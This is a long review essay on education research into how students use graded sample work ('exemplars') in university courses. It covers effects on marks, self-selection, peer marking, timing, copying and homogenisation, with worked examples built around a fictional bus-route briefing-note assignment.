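In *Students use of exemplars to support academic writing in higher education*, Carter, Salamonson and colleagues (2018) reviewed ten studies and found that students can value a sample without earning better marks.

Handley and Williams's students got marks no higher than those of the previous year's students, who had not had the online samples. This is discouraging, but a difference in ability between the two classes could have hidden an effect or created one. Marking could also have hidden an effect. If teachers refresh their sense of quality by looking through the pile of student work, as Sadler observed, they may mark more strictly when the whole class improves.

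Averages can also hide changes in the spread of marks. *Half-baked essays* (2024) describes a radiography course of 48 students that introduced nine short sample essays. The average mark and the pass rate fell slightly from the previous year, but many more students scored 80% or above. With so few students, both changes could easily be due to differences between the two years' students.

### Students who open the file and students who don't

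Researchers can use the course website's records to compare students who opened the samples with those who didn't, instead of comparing different years. Scoles, Huxham and McArthur did this in *No longer exempt from good practice* (2013), after giving students samples of real exam work, generally of different qualities. Among the 520 students analysed, those who had opened the samples scored better on the final exam.

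The students chose their own groups, a problem known as self-selection. Keener students open more files, but they also attend more lectures and start revising earlier, so they would probably have done better in the exam even without the samples.

Suppose that 200 students take the public administration course and the posted notes teach them nothing at all. Half of the students are keen and average 20 marks out of 30, while the others average 16:

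| Students | Opened the samples | Average mark | Did not open them | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Others | 30 | 16 | 70 | 16 |
| Whole class | 110 | 18.9 | 90 | 16.9 |

The students who opened the samples are two marks ahead, although the samples had no effect. The gap disappears if the teacher compares keen students only with each other, and does the same for the rest. Researchers call this adjusting for a difference between groups. But nobody can observe keenness directly, so they have to use a substitute such as earlier marks.

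Scoles and colleagues report an association between using the samples and scoring well, but mention no adjustment for earlier marks in their summary. The samples may have helped students score higher, or better students may have been more likely to use them.

Williams and colleagues made a partial adjustment. Their study used samples in a lecture instead of posting them, but students still chose whether to come. In the activity, students scored six sample answers to each of two questions and heard the teacher's scores. Before this, the researchers had predicted who was likely to fail the course, using lab reports, quizzes, school results, whether students had taken chemistry at school, and whether they were Australian. They then compared students who attended with those who did not, separately for each level of risk:

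| Students | Median on the exam's short-answer questions | Failed the course |
|---|---|---|
| At risk, attended (78) | 39% | 34% |
| At risk, did not attend (115) | 27% | 60% |
| Not at risk, attended (211) | 62% | 6% |
| Not at risk, did not attend (213) | 50% | 17% |

Students who attended were 12 points ahead in both groups, so the gap isn't simply due to students with better records attending. But two students with the same predicted risk may still differ in how hard they intend to work, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have been more motivated.

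The failure rates suggest that the students who attended also did better on work that the activity didn't cover, either because they were keener or because the activity prompted them to study more. The short-answer questions counted for 20% of the course mark, so a 12-point lead on them is worth only 2.4 points overall. Unless a great many students were within a few points of passing, this can't account for the difference between failure rates of 34% and 60%.

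### The nursing students

Self-selection can also hide a benefit. Carter, Halcomb and colleagues (2019), in *Does the use of annotated exemplars by nursing students predict academic performance?*, followed 1,120 second-year students at an Australian university who had access to an annotated sample for an essay. The 49.5% who used it got no higher marks than the others, but they also tended to be older, female and born outside Australia, and were more active on the course website.

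If website activity is a sign of keenness, the students who used the sample should already have had an advantage, so the result counts against the sample. But some of the students born abroad were probably writing in a second language and might have scored lower than their classmates without the sample. It could have helped them catch up without putting them ahead. The researchers said it was unclear how students would have performed without it.

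The adjustment doesn't settle the question. *Feed-forward* (Carter, 2021), a thesis on the same students, lists a multivariate logistic regression among its methods. This technique predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several characteristics, so it can show, for example, whether older students are more likely to use the sample after allowing for where they were born. Neither work's summary mentions adjusting the essay marks for earlier grades.

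The students' own accounts are more favourable. For *It keeps me on track*, researchers interviewed 12 of the students, chosen because they had used the sample in different ways. Carter reports that two thirds of them used it as a blueprint for structuring or guiding the essay and to check that they were on the right track. This may explain why marks didn't rise, since a blueprint helps with structure, and a well-structured essay can still weigh its evidence badly.

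A survey isn't a reliable guide to how many students open a file. Nearly all the trainee teachers who answered the survey by Grainger and colleagues had opened the samples, but they had volunteered to take part. In the nursing course, where the researchers had records for everyone, half the students never used the sample.

### Whether the annotations themselves help

A researcher can avoid the self-selection in the studies above by deciding who gets the samples. *Is there a correlation between providing exemplars and a change in student marks?* (Newlyn, 2017) covers eight years of an Australian university unit in which some groups of students received samples for the final exam and others did not. Newlyn concluded that the samples were highly valuable for improving marks. But students' ability and the exams can differ from year to year. An earlier study by Newlyn and others, on a law essay,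 found no significant effect over four years.

Newlyn compared having samples with having none, so that comparison can't show what annotations add. The other studies described here can't show it either, because none gave one group annotated samples and another the same samples without comments. In 2018, Grainger and colleagues proposed an experiment that would include this comparison. Four years later, To, Panadero and Carless reviewed 40 studies of exemplars and found that researchers often took measurements only after the teaching. The reviewers were still asking for controlled experiments to separate the effect of exemplars from the effects of rubrics, peer assessment and other methods that teachers combine with them.

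There are two reasons to annotate samples. Sadler argues that a few samples can convey a standard if each comes with an explanation, and many students like the comments. These reasons justify an hour's work on samples that the teacher will use again next year, but not commenting on every line or expecting marks to rise just because the samples are on the course page.

A department could test annotation with little extra work by posting the same notes to everyone, giving the comments only to a randomly chosen half of the students, and then comparing the two halves' marks. The comparison should include students who never opened the file, and markers shouldn't know which half a student was in. The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching at British universities, says that ethical concerns ruled out a control group for its own exercise with marked samples. Swapping the halves for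 the next assignment would address much of that concern, since everyone would get the comments once.

One class is probably too small, judging by the number of students Bouwer and colleagues said their essay experiment would have needed, so several teachers would have to pool their results. Students who get the comments would also have to avoid sharing them with friends in the other half until the first assignment was handed in.

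## When to show the samples and what students should do with them

A teacher who posts graded Route 27 notes on the course page can't control when students read them. One student may open them the day the teacher sets the assignment, another halfway through a draft, and a third the night before the deadline. A teacher who uses the notes in class has to choose when to show them and what students should do besides read them.

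### Before, during or after the first draft

*A systematic review of the educational uses and effects of exemplars* (To, Panadero and Carless, 2022) covers 40 studies, and its main advice for teachers is that students should write a draft before they see the samples. They can then compare their own work with the samples and improve it without waiting for the teacher. For example, a student who has already written that the city should "keep the situation under review" may recognise the same empty advice in the middling passage. Without a draft of their own, they would see it only as someone else's mistake.

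Larry Ferlazzo, a teacher and blogger, objected to a study that gave students rubrics and examples only after their first draft, as Lipnevich's experiments did. He knew of no teachers who would do this on their own, and thought most of his students would be "pretty angry" if he did. Their anger would be reasonable, because a student who has never seen a briefing note may spend the whole draft on a history of the city's buses and then have to start again. ASCD's *Making the Most of Mentor Texts*, an article for schoolteachers, recommends that students study good models before drafting, while drafting and while revising.

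Having students draft before they see samples is a well-reasoned proposal, but it still needs testing. A fair test would give one group the samples before drafting and another group the same samples afterwards, with equal time for the work. None of the experiments described so far did this. Charney and Carlson's psychology students consulted samples while they wrote, and the German pupils received theirs after a first essay, but the two studies differ in so many other ways that we can't learn anything about timing by comparing them. The 2022 reviewers were still calling for controlled experiments, so tests of timing were probably scarce then.

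The two sides are partly talking about different things. Students need to know what kind of document to write before they start, but they can learn how good it has to be once they have work of their own to compare with the samples. The teacher could therefore start with a sound briefing note on another subject, such as closing a branch library, and keep back the graded Route 27 notes until students have a rough draft. One of the Hong Kong teachers Smyth and Carless interviewed asks students for an outline or a draft before they see a sample. An outline may be enough for a short note, since it commits the student to a recommendation and to some objections.

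Students also need time to act on what they notice. *Using Exemplar Assignments to Enhance Student Feedback*, from the University of Warwick, describes a class of about 40 health care management students at De Montfort University who marked three old essays in week 8 of term. Their own essay was due in week 11, and they complained that the exercise came too late.

### Marking a sample

Reading samples is the easiest task to give students and probably the least useful. *Why Lecturers use Exemplars and how they use them* cites Hendry and others for the view that students get "little or no overall benefit" from samples given without direction or support. Marking a sample takes more effort, and students also have to make a judgment that could be wrong.

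Rust, Price and O'Donovan (2003), in *Improving students’ learning by developing their understanding of assessment criteria and processes*, studied first-year business students at Oxford Brookes University. The students received two old assignments, one excellent and one a borderline pass, with a marksheet that listed the criteria and described each grade. They had to grade both alone and give reasons. The researchers analysed 116 sheets from the first year of the project:

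| Sample | A | B+ | B | C | Fail | No grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent (tutors gave an A) | 34 | 16 | 0 | 63 | 0 | 3 |
| Borderline pass (tutors gave a C) | 0 | 1 | 22 | 87 | 3 | 3 |

Almost every student could tell which assignment was better, but more than half gave the excellent one a C. At least 34 must have given both samples a C, presumably with different percentage marks. These students could rank the samples but did not know how good the better one was. They justified their grades mostly by structure, presentation and referencing, and were reluctant to use criteria such as analysis and evaluation.

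The De Montfort students, who had no criteria, made the opposite mistake. One recalled giving 75% to an essay the teacher had marked at 62%.

*Show AND tell* (Kean, 2012) describes how first-year students at Leeds Metropolitan University got better at judging press releases. In week 3 they each wrote one, and the class voted for the best. The winner didn't meet the criteria Kean had taught them. In week 5 they marked classmates' work with a rubric, and most still couldn't identify quality. In week 7 they sat a mock exam, and Kean returned it with comments and a mark. They then graded three of the previous year's answers to the same exam, which had earned 68%, 52% and 35%, and most gave the right grades.

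Kean credited the feedback students received on their own attempt, followed by judging someone else's. This supports having students draft first, although they had also practiced for several more weeks. Three samples so far apart in quality may also be easier to grade than classmates' scripts.

*Feed-forward assessment, exemplars and peer marking* reports a similar exercise, after which results improved for students of every ability. The students generally judged the samples accurately, but had some difficulty seeing that high-quality work can take different forms. Students in the Route 27 class might therefore undervalue whichever of the two 27-mark notes disagrees with their own recommendation.

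### Comparing marks with classmates

At Oxford Brookes, students brought their marksheets to a 90-minute workshop and discussed the samples in small groups. Before hearing the tutors' grades, 8 of the 39 groups moved their own grades closer to them, and none moved further away. Some groups had been right from the start. Groups tend to drop their members' most extreme marks, so part of the movement may have come from compromise.

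Students who compromise on a mark can arrive at the right one without learning why it is right. For example, if one student gives the middling bus passage 2 for weighing the evidence and another gives it 4, they might settle on 3, which matches the teacher's mark. Some De Montfort groups did average their marks.

In *Making productive use of exemplars* (2015), To and Carless asked groups of three or four students in an academic English course at a Hong Kong college to decide which of two essays was better and which strategies each writer had used. Their teacher, To, was doing action research, in which a teacher tries a method, collects reactions, changes the method and tries again. She taught 69 students in the first round and 68 a year later.

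The groups identified the stronger essay and its strategies. Students said that classmates explained ideas in simpler words and that they could ask questions they would have been embarrassed to ask in front of the class. But a colleague who watched the first round noticed that most groups discussed the merits of the good essay, and few discussed its weaknesses or how to improve the weak one. Students in the second round did this when To set it as a task, so the first groups might have done it too if she had asked from the start.

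### Hearing the teacher explain the grade

After the group work in the first round, To questioned students in front of the class. About half of the written comments said this helped them understand the requirements, and only 4% were complaints that she talked too much. To was less satisfied, and wrote in her journal that she had planned the conversation so that students' responses would fit her plan. In the second round, groups presented their analysis of the good essay and their improvements to the weak one, and she responded. One student still found her response the most useful part because it confirmed whether the class had understood the essays correctly.

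To and Carless concluded that students understand more when they take a more active part. They did not compare marks between the two rounds, so this conclusion is based on participants' comments and the researchers' observations. The published percentages for the first round are possible for 49 students but not for 69, so some students' comments may be missing.

Students' marks provide some evidence that the teacher's explanation matters. To and Carless describe a study by Hendry, Armstrong and Bromberger of a first-year law course, in which three teachers used the same three samples and began with group discussion. One then led a discussion of the samples, another talked mainly about what was wrong with them, and the third did nothing more. The first teacher's students earned higher marks. But each method had only one teacher, so the first may have been better at teaching law.

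Hendry, White and Herbert (2016), in *Providing exemplar-based 'feedforward' before an assessment*, analysed a questionnaire and students' grades and found that the teacher's explanation of the samples was an important positive factor in achievement. They also found that some students understood the quality expected of them but did not improve. These students met Sadler's first condition, having a concept of the standard, but still couldn't produce work that reached it.

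### Whether the workshop raised marks

The Oxford Brookes workshop combined all the activities described so far. After the first group discussion, a tutor compared the groups' reasons with the criteria and explained each criterion. The groups then reviewed the grades they had given, and the tutor handed out marked and annotated copies and discussed them. Students submitted their own coursework three weeks later.

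The workshop was optional. Rust and colleagues compared those who came with those who didn't, in two successive years, and used coursework from another module, which students had handed in before the workshop, as a baseline:

| Coursework | Attended | Did not attend | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year: before the workshop | 58.6 | 57.8 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| First year: three weeks after | 59.8 | 54.1 | 5.6 | 0.60 |
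| First year: another module, a year later | 57.9 | 51.3 | 6.6 | 0.55 |
| Second year: before the workshop | 58.7 | 55.8 | 2.9 | 0.31 |
| Second year: three weeks after | 59.9 | 52.9 | 7.0 | 0.69 |

(The figures are percentage marks. Gaps come from the unrounded averages.)

Every student had received the two samples, and Rust and colleagues thought the annotated copies had inevitably circulated widely. The gap is therefore better evidence for the value of marking and discussing samples than for the value of having them.

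The baseline is useful because volunteers who were simply better students should already have been well ahead. But it is weaker than it looks, as the statistics show that it covers only about 193 of the 294 students in the first year and 135 of the 321 in the second. In the second year, the volunteers were already almost three marks ahead. Subtracting the earlier gaps leaves an advantage of four or five marks, which is still large for 90 minutes of teaching and some preparation. Some of that advantage may come from students who turned up because they were working harder by the end of term.

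The gap a year later could mean that the learning lasted, or that the same students were still keener. Rust and colleagues chose this later module because its task and criteria were similar, so they made no claim about other kinds of work.

The workshop did not make students better at grading themselves. In the second year, 39% of attendees predicted their own overall grade correctly, compared with 45% of non-attendees. Attendees were less likely to overestimate it by two grades or more (9% against 17%) and more likely to underestimate it (34% against 17%). The researchers suggested that these students had seen what really good work looks like and had become harder on their own.

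At De Montfort, the average essay mark rose from 49% to 53% in the year of the marking session, and the failure rate fell from 28% to 3%. That is a fall from about nine failures to one, which is unlikely to be pure luck. But the two years had different students, with fewer than 40 in each.

### Going back to one's own draft

Some of Hendry's students understood the standard but didn't improve, which is a good reason to spend class time on revision. *Why Lecturers use Exemplars and how they use them* found that the Auckland lecturers seemed to expect students to apply what they learned from samples, but didn't mention using samples to teach students to monitor their own work. It concluded that students need practice judging and adjusting their work while they produce it.

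Hawe, Dixon, Murray and Chandler observed two teacher educators who planned ways for students to apply what they learned in class to their own assignments, and held focus groups with 18 of the students. The students compared their unfinished assignments with what they had learned, and used the comparison to bring their work closer to the expected standard. The study shows that students can make this connection when teachers deliberately support it, but it doesn't measure how much the assignments improved.

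Revising someone else's work is a step towards this. In To's second round, some students said that reworking the weak essay would help them avoid similar mistakes. One said that identifying weaknesses and improving them are "two different things". Another could improve the weak sample but kept making mistakes in their own writing, and wanted the teacher to comment on that instead. A teacher with time for only one of these tasks should probably have students revise their own drafts.

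### How a discussion succeeds or fails

Carless and Chan, in *Managing Dialogic Use of Exemplars*, recorded what a teacher and students said about samples in a Hong Kong class of nine trainee science teachers. Chan taught and Carless observed. The students had to write a reflective essay, and at home they read two excellent essays on other topics. In class, they spent 10 minutes hearing the purpose of the exercise, 50 minutes working in pairs and 40 minutes on short presentations and discussion.

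One presenter reported that the class disagreed about whether an essay may contain a table. Chan asked the students who opposed tables for their reasons and restated each student's view without judging it. One student said that a table restricts the writer's ideas, and another that it might work if the writer goes on to discuss the information. Chan waited until Carless had given his opinion before saying that tables are acceptable when they advance the argument. One student wrote afterwards that this contradicted their earlier belief. If Chan had given the answer first, the students would have had the rule but little reason to work out when it applies.

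Some students defer to the teacher. One of Chan's students said that when a teacher gives too much guidance, "you tend to follow his format". Others give way to confident classmates. A student in To's class said the group "tried to persuade me" that one essay was better, and wanted to know what the teacher thought. Students are less likely to give way if they have written down a mark and a reason before anyone speaks. The Oxford Brookes students had to leave the original grades on their sheets unchanged, and Kean's students voted with their eyes closed.

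The teacher can also ask a student who has changed their mind to explain why. Chan did this when she overheard a student, Linda, changing her mind. Linda had admired one writer for giving plenty of evidence, until her partner pointed out that the evidence showed the lesson had worked, when the essay was supposed to show how the writer's views had changed. Carless and Chan admit that such remarks are harder to overhear in a larger class.

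Chan ended the class without summarizing what makes a good reflective essay, partly because he ran out of time and partly because he wanted students to form their own idea of quality. His students were about evenly split over the lack of a summary. Most of his colleagues thought a discussion should reach some consensus. Carless, who had been sure the class needed a summary, became less certain after hearing the students.

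The case for ending with a clear answer is stronger when the samples are graded, because students who never hear the grade may leave with a mistaken standard. Over half of the Oxford Brookes students thought an A was a C, and Kean's class chose the wrong winner. The teacher should give the grade, but only after students have defended their own.

### A 60-minute session on the briefing note

The following plan for a class of 24 combines steps from these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole. The De Montfort students found reading 9,000 words in about 75 minutes too much, so in this plan students read the samples at home and concentrate in class on one criterion, which is weighing the evidence.

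A week before, each student uploads a rough draft of the note. The teacher then releases three notes without showing their marks: a 27-mark note for minibuses, a 27-mark note for keeping the bus another year, and a 17-mark note for minibuses. Their weighing passages earned 6, 6 and 3 marks. Students read the notes and bring their own drafts to class.

| Minutes | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
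| 0–3 | The teacher explains that the class will mark three passages and then use what it learns on its own drafts. | Students know why they are judging other people's work. |
| 3–10 | Working alone, students reread the weighing passages, mark each out of 6, and underline the sentence that decided the mark. They may not change these marks later. | Everyone commits to a view before hearing a confident classmate. |
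| 10–22 | Groups of four compare marks and agree on one for each passage. They may not average, and must give a reason from the text. | Students have to explain their reasons, and notice what others saw. |
| 22–32 | The teacher writes the groups' marks on the board and asks the groups furthest apart to explain. The teacher restates their reasons without saying who is right. | Students test their reasons while the answer is still open. |
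| 32–42 | The teacher announces the marks, explains them, and says what didn't count, such as which option the writer chose. | Students correct their idea of the standard. |
| 42–55 | Students find the objections in their own drafts and rewrite that paragraph. The teacher walks round and helps. | Students practise closing the gap while they can still ask for help. |
| 55–60 | Students write down what they changed and what they still have to fix, and hand it in. | Students leave with a plan, and the teacher finds out what they took from the session. |

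Students will probably disagree most about the middling passage. One group may give it a 5 because it mentions two objections, and another a 3 because they don't affect its advice. The teacher can ask both groups to cross out the sentences about objections and see whether the advice changes. Students can then try the same test on their own drafts between minutes 42 and 55.

Students who arrive without a draft can still mark the passages, and can rewrite the 3-mark passage while the others revise. If the session starts late, the teacher should shorten the group reports and keep the 13 minutes for revision, since students who leave without changing their drafts may not revise them later. Covering all five criteria will take more than one session. The Oxford Brookes tutors spent 90 minutes on two samples, even though their students had already graded them at home.

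## Preventing copying and sameness

In the last part of that session, students rewrite a paragraph with two 27-mark notes about the same bus in front of them. The quickest way to improve the paragraph is to borrow the first writer's solution and advise the city to keep the two earliest buses. If most of the class does this, the teacher gets notes with the same advice and can't tell who has learned to weigh evidence.

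### Three things people call copying

Teachers talk about copying when students do any of the following, but the right response differs:

| What the student does | Example | Name | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in another writer's words or ideas as their own | Reuses the sentence about late minibuses | Plagiarism | Forbid it, and change the task each year |
| Takes over something the standard requires | Moves the recommendation to the first paragraph | Learning a convention | Encourage it |
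| Takes over something that doesn't affect the mark | Gives exactly three figures because the sample does | Imitation | Show good notes without it |

The teacher can tell a convention from an incidental feature by asking whether an otherwise equally good note without the feature would lose marks. A note would lose marks if it left its recommendation until the second page, but not because it had five figures or recommended keeping the bus.

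Phrasing can fall into any of the three rows. Charney and Carlson point out that psychologists describe experimental designs in stock phrases, and that a student who borrows these may be learning to write like a psychologist. Copying a whole sentence of argument does not teach a student to do that.

Homogenisation means that work across a group becomes more alike, which isn't always bad. If all 30 students in a class learn to put the recommendation first, their notes become more alike and better. The worry is that the students will also all recommend the same thing for the same reason.

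### Why shared features look compulsory

When good notes make opposite recommendations, students can see that neither one is compulsory. But if every good note mentions the hospital staff, a student can't tell whether a good note has to mention them or the writers happened to choose the same objection, so the safe choice is to mention them.

Similarly, students may leave out material that no sample contains. In Charney and Carlson's experiment, students who saw samples without grades used 18% of the facts that appeared in none of the samples, while students who had no samples used 24%. But students who saw the same samples with grades also used 24%, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

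People also copy features without any such reasoning. Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, gave 94 psychology students 20 minutes to invent creatures for an imaginary planet like Earth. About half first looked for 90 seconds at three drawings of creatures that all had four legs, antennae and a tail. On average, 37% of the creatures these students drew had a tail, compared with 15% for the students who saw no drawings. For antennae, the figures were 17% and 5%. The number of four-legged creatures hardly differed.

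The students may have assumed that the researchers wanted creatures like the examples. In a later experiment with 80 students, the researchers therefore told one group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible. They told another group to draw creatures like the examples:

| Group | Creatures with a tail | Average for tail, antennae and four legs |
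|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 16% |
| Examples only | 34% | 25% |
| Examples, with a request to be different | 53% | 33% |
| Examples, with a request to be similar | 62% | 44% |

Asking students to be different did not reduce the borrowing. Those who were asked borrowed more than those who saw the examples without comment, though that gap could be due to chance. Smith and colleagues concluded that people remember the examples without meaning to. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit of the request. Drawing aliens is also very different from writing a briefing note, which students can check and revise.

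Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jansson and Smith with more practical tasks, such as designing a measuring cup for blind people. Engineering students and professional designers reused features of an example even when those features were unsuitable or the researchers had told them not to use them. The example measuring cup had no overflow device, and people who had seen it tended to leave one out too.

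People can pick up a general theme from examples, even if they couldn't point to a specific feature that conveys it. Marsh, Bink and Hicks showed people examples whose shared features all suggested hostility. The people then invented creatures with hostile features that appeared in none of the examples. So if every sample note treats Route 27 mainly as a cost, students could write only about money without reusing a phrase or a figure, and text-matching software would not detect the similarity.

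Cook found in *How Evaluations of Recent Experience Constrain Creativity* that people conformed most to examples they believed came from highly credible sources, such as experts. Labeling a student's note 27 out of 30 might also make people conform to it more. The evidence is mixed, because Charney and Carlson's students used facts from the weaker samples just as often when the grades were visible.

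Some of what samples and students' work have in common is there because most writers include the obvious facts, with or without samples. Charney and Carlson used five samples on each topic and counted how many of them contained each fact. Students who had samples used 17% of the facts that appeared in only one of the five, and 88% of those that appeared in all five. Students who had seen no samples used 14% and 78% of the same facts, so the higher figure for repeated facts is not strong evidence that repetition makes a fact seem compulsory. Having samples added between 3 and 10 percentage points, and the researchers found no reliable sign that this increase was larger for facts repeated in more samples.

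### The case against models

Critics of model texts object to more than borrowed details. In *The ‘training wheels’ of academic essay writing*, Hamilton (2016) summarises objections that Macbeth compiled in 2010. According to these objections, models misrepresent the writing process, hold back students' sense of themselves as writers, limit what they express, and don't transfer easily to other writing tasks. Models can also make students think that conventions never change.

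According to the University of New Brunswick's *Should I provide assignment examples?*, instructors often fear that students will write their own version of the examples they see instead of what they could have imagined for themselves. McGill University's *Use exemplars to clarify assessment expectations* describes the concern that successful samples map "a narrow path to success".

Bazerman, who studies writing, allows only that models of the writing process and of the forms of texts "may be of limited pedagogic use". He is criticizing general descriptions by psychologists and linguists, so his criticism applies to a graded briefing note only if students read it as a description of how all briefing notes work.

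Macbeth still saw a place for models in teaching. Hamilton reports her argument that a model is useful to a beginner partly because it is incomplete, and that students learn by discovering what it lacks. For example, a student who tries to fit their own evidence into the structure of the strong bus note might find no place for an objection they can't put a price on.

Hamilton adds that some beginners need to imitate for a while, and that teachers should explicitly permit it. This is a reasonable reply to critics who judge a student's first essay as if the student would never write another. This reply holds only if students later move away from the model, and Hamilton, who draws on the literature and his own teaching experience, offers no measurements of whether they do.

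### Feeling creative and being different

Samples can also widen what a student can do because, as Sadler noted, they supply techniques. A student who has seen one writer change their advice to meet an objection, and another add a condition to theirs, knows two ways to respond and may have known none before.

Students in the interaction design class described earlier, who marked past projects before starting their own, were mostly positive about the exercise, and most thought it had made them more aware of the need to produce an original design. The questionnaire covered whether seeing the examples had made it hard to be creative and whether students had modelled their project on a good one. The study was small, and it recorded students' opinions of their own work, which can't show whether their projects resembled one another.

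*What happened to creativity in the classroom?* (Henrickson and Zaphir, 2025) describes a University of Queensland course in which 150 students submitted proposals for a creative assignment and had only four ideas among them. The wording differed, and because the students had worked independently, Henrickson and Zaphir thought they might well have believed they were being creative.

Even an outside judge's opinion of each piece doesn't reveal how varied a set is. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, repeated the alien task online with 81 people, who drew in two sessions of seven minutes. Some saw three examples before the first session, some before the second and some before both, while others saw none. The examples again had four legs, antennae and a tail. Other people, who didn't know which group had produced a drawing, recorded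 its features and rated how creative it was from 1 to 7:

| Saw the examples | Example features per drawing | Uncommon features per drawing | Creativity rating | Drawings per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.39 | 0.95 | 3.71 | 4.00 |
| Before the first session | 0.57 | 1.15 | 4.10 | 3.00 |
| Before the second session | 0.52 | 0.78 | 3.43 | 3.68 |
| Before both | 0.64 | 1.21 | 4.22 | 3.00 |

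Uncommon features included pouches and tentacles. People who saw the examples early, or twice, borrowed more from them and also drew creatures that raters found more creative. They made fewer drawings, so the higher ratings may partly reflect the extra time they spent on each one. But borrowing clearly doesn't rule out creativity. Each drawing can be more inventive than it would have been without the examples, even if more of the drawings have tails.

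Kulkarni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that suggests why. People who had seen examples drew fewer common features, such as noses and mouths, and just as many unusual ones, so the borrowed features replaced ordinary ones. This matters for the case against samples, because students without samples fall back on forms they already know. Many would probably write the briefing note as a school essay, with arguments for, arguments against and a conclusion, so a sample may replace one kind of sameness with another.

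Few classroom studies seem to measure how alike students' work becomes after they have seen samples. The closest evidence comes from Charney and Carlson's count of facts and from the drawing experiments. Both measure what people took from the samples, not how similar their work was to one another's. So neither critics nor defenders of using samples can say how much they narrow the range of work in an ordinary class.

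### Measuring sameness in a class of 30

A teacher can measure this with two classes of 30 that have the same assignment. Every student first hands in a short plan that states their recommendation and their main argument for it. One class then studies the 27-mark note that advises the city to use minibuses but keep the two earliest buses. The other class spends the same time on the file. When the finished notes come in, a colleague removes the names, mixes the two piles and sorts the notes by main argument. The results might look like this:

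| Notes that use the sample's main argument | Class with the sample | Class without |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Finished notes | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Increase | 9 | 3 |

The sample probably accounts for six of the nine extra notes. The second class shows that about three students would have found the argument anyway, since everyone reads the same survey and the early shifts stand out in it. A teacher with only the first class would blame the sample for all nine.

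The result would still be uncertain, because the gap between 15 and 9 notes is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 24 points either way. To reduce the margin to 10 points, the teacher would need about 180 students, or six classes, in each group. That estimate is optimistic because students in the same class share ideas. Several teachers could pool their counts over a few years.

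This count also misses sameness unrelated to the sample. For a broader measure, the colleague can calculate the chance that two notes picked at random from a class use the same main argument. For each argument, the colleague multiplies the number of notes that use it by that number minus one, then adds up the results and divides by 870 (30 × 29).

Suppose each class planned 30 notes, spread evenly over five arguments. The chance that two notes picked at random from the same class make the same argument would be (5 × 6 × 5) / (30 × 29), or 17%. If the finished notes in the class with the sample split 15, 6, 4, 3 and 2 across the arguments, the chance rises to 260/870, or 30%. If those in the other class split 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3, it rises to 20%.

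A higher figure is not necessarily bad. If keeping the two earliest buses is the best advice, more students may have reached it because they learned from the sample to take the early shifts seriously. A marker who doesn't know which class each note came from can check whether the notes with this argument also weigh the evidence better. The colleague should also count how many notes use a convention from the sample, such as putting the recommendation first. If that has spread too, students have learned something useful from the sample along with its argument.

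### Other reasons why students' work is alike

A teacher can also use the class without samples to help find out whether something other than the samples is making the notes alike. When Henrickson and Zaphir gave their assignment to several generative AI systems, the answers contained the same four ideas, which did not follow clearly from the course content. They couldn't tell which students had used AI, or how much.

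Ghazal (2025), a pharmacy lecturer at Kingston University, warns that a very detailed brief with a rubric for every component is also likely to lead all students to produce similar work. This is one lecturer's opinion, but the worry about samples rests on the same reasoning, that students include whatever seems compulsory.

If the work is as uniform in one class as in the other, withdrawing the samples won't help. The teacher could shorten the brief, or give each group of students a different bus route with its own figures. Different routes would at least give the AI systems different material to work from, and would make it harder for students to reuse one another's arguments.

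### Choosing samples that differ

Showing several samples, as the lecturers in *Why Lecturers use Exemplars and how they use them* did, doesn't by itself stop students from copying. In the experiments with aliens, people saw three examples and still borrowed from them, because all three had the same features. The samples have to differ in whatever the teacher wants students to decide for themselves.

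To check this, the teacher can list everything the good samples share and cross out what the standard requires. On the bus task, the two 27-mark notes make opposite recommendations, which seems varied enough. But they also share these features:

- They put the recommendation first, which the standard requires.
- They rely on the hospital staff and the late minibuses.
- They end in a compromise, by keeping two buses or by keeping the whole route for a year.

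A student could reasonably conclude from the two samples that a good note must compromise with its critics. The rubric gives full marks to a writer who either changes the advice or defends it, but neither sample shows a writer defending the advice against the main objection. A third good note could recommend replacing every bus at once and explain why the savings matter more than some late arrivals. Adding the note about the hospital entrance would widen the range further, if the markers can agree on its grade.

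Showing a varied set of good samples is the remedy with the clearest logic, since a feature can't be compulsory if a top-graded note lacks it. But none of the studies described here compared a varied set with a uniform one and measured how varied the students' work was. Students might also follow one of three patterns instead of a single one, which would be only a modest improvement.

### Samples on another subject

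Setting the sample on a different topic from the assignment largely prevents plagiarism and makes students find their own argument. Students writing about early buses, for example, can't copy their advice from a sample note about closing a branch library. A different topic is less effective at preventing imitation. The American undergraduates who modelled their research proposals on the best sample did so even though each had chosen their own topic.

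Charney and Carlson's samples, which also covered a different subject from the students' own reports, had mixed effects. Students could be assigned either of two experiments to describe, and one was harder because its word lists confused many of them. For the harder experiment, students with samples included 56% of the essential facts, compared with 45% for those without, but they also included 36% of the unnecessary facts, compared with 19%. For the easier experiment, the samples made no reliable difference. Students could evidently learn from a sample on one subject what kind of information to include in a report on another, but they also picked up the habit of including unnecessary facts.

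The experiment had no group with samples on the same subject, so it doesn't show how much copying the change of subject prevented. Changing the subject also has a drawback, because a note about a library can show what weighing an objection looks like but not how much the objections in the bus file should count. The teacher still needs to show the bus notes once students have a rough draft.

Carless recommends that students start work before they see samples, partly to protect their creativity. The alien experiment is a reason for caution, because people who first saw the examples halfway through borrowed from them without producing more creative drawings. However, those people were starting new drawings, while a student with a draft would be revising it.

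### Warnings and marks for originality

The easiest remedy is to tell students which features of a sample are incidental. McGill University suggests that explaining why the class is looking at samples can discourage simple copying. The experiments give little reason to rely on a warning alone, since people still borrowed from the alien drawings after being asked to be different, and from the cup designs after being told to avoid a particular feature.

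Charney and Carlson warn that students may treat a critical comment on a sample as a rule, even when several other choices would have been acceptable. They describe a study by Stolarek in which people wrote in an invented genre. Those who had a model with either guidelines or an explanation of the model wrote better than those who had only the model or only the guidelines. Having all three did not seem to help further.

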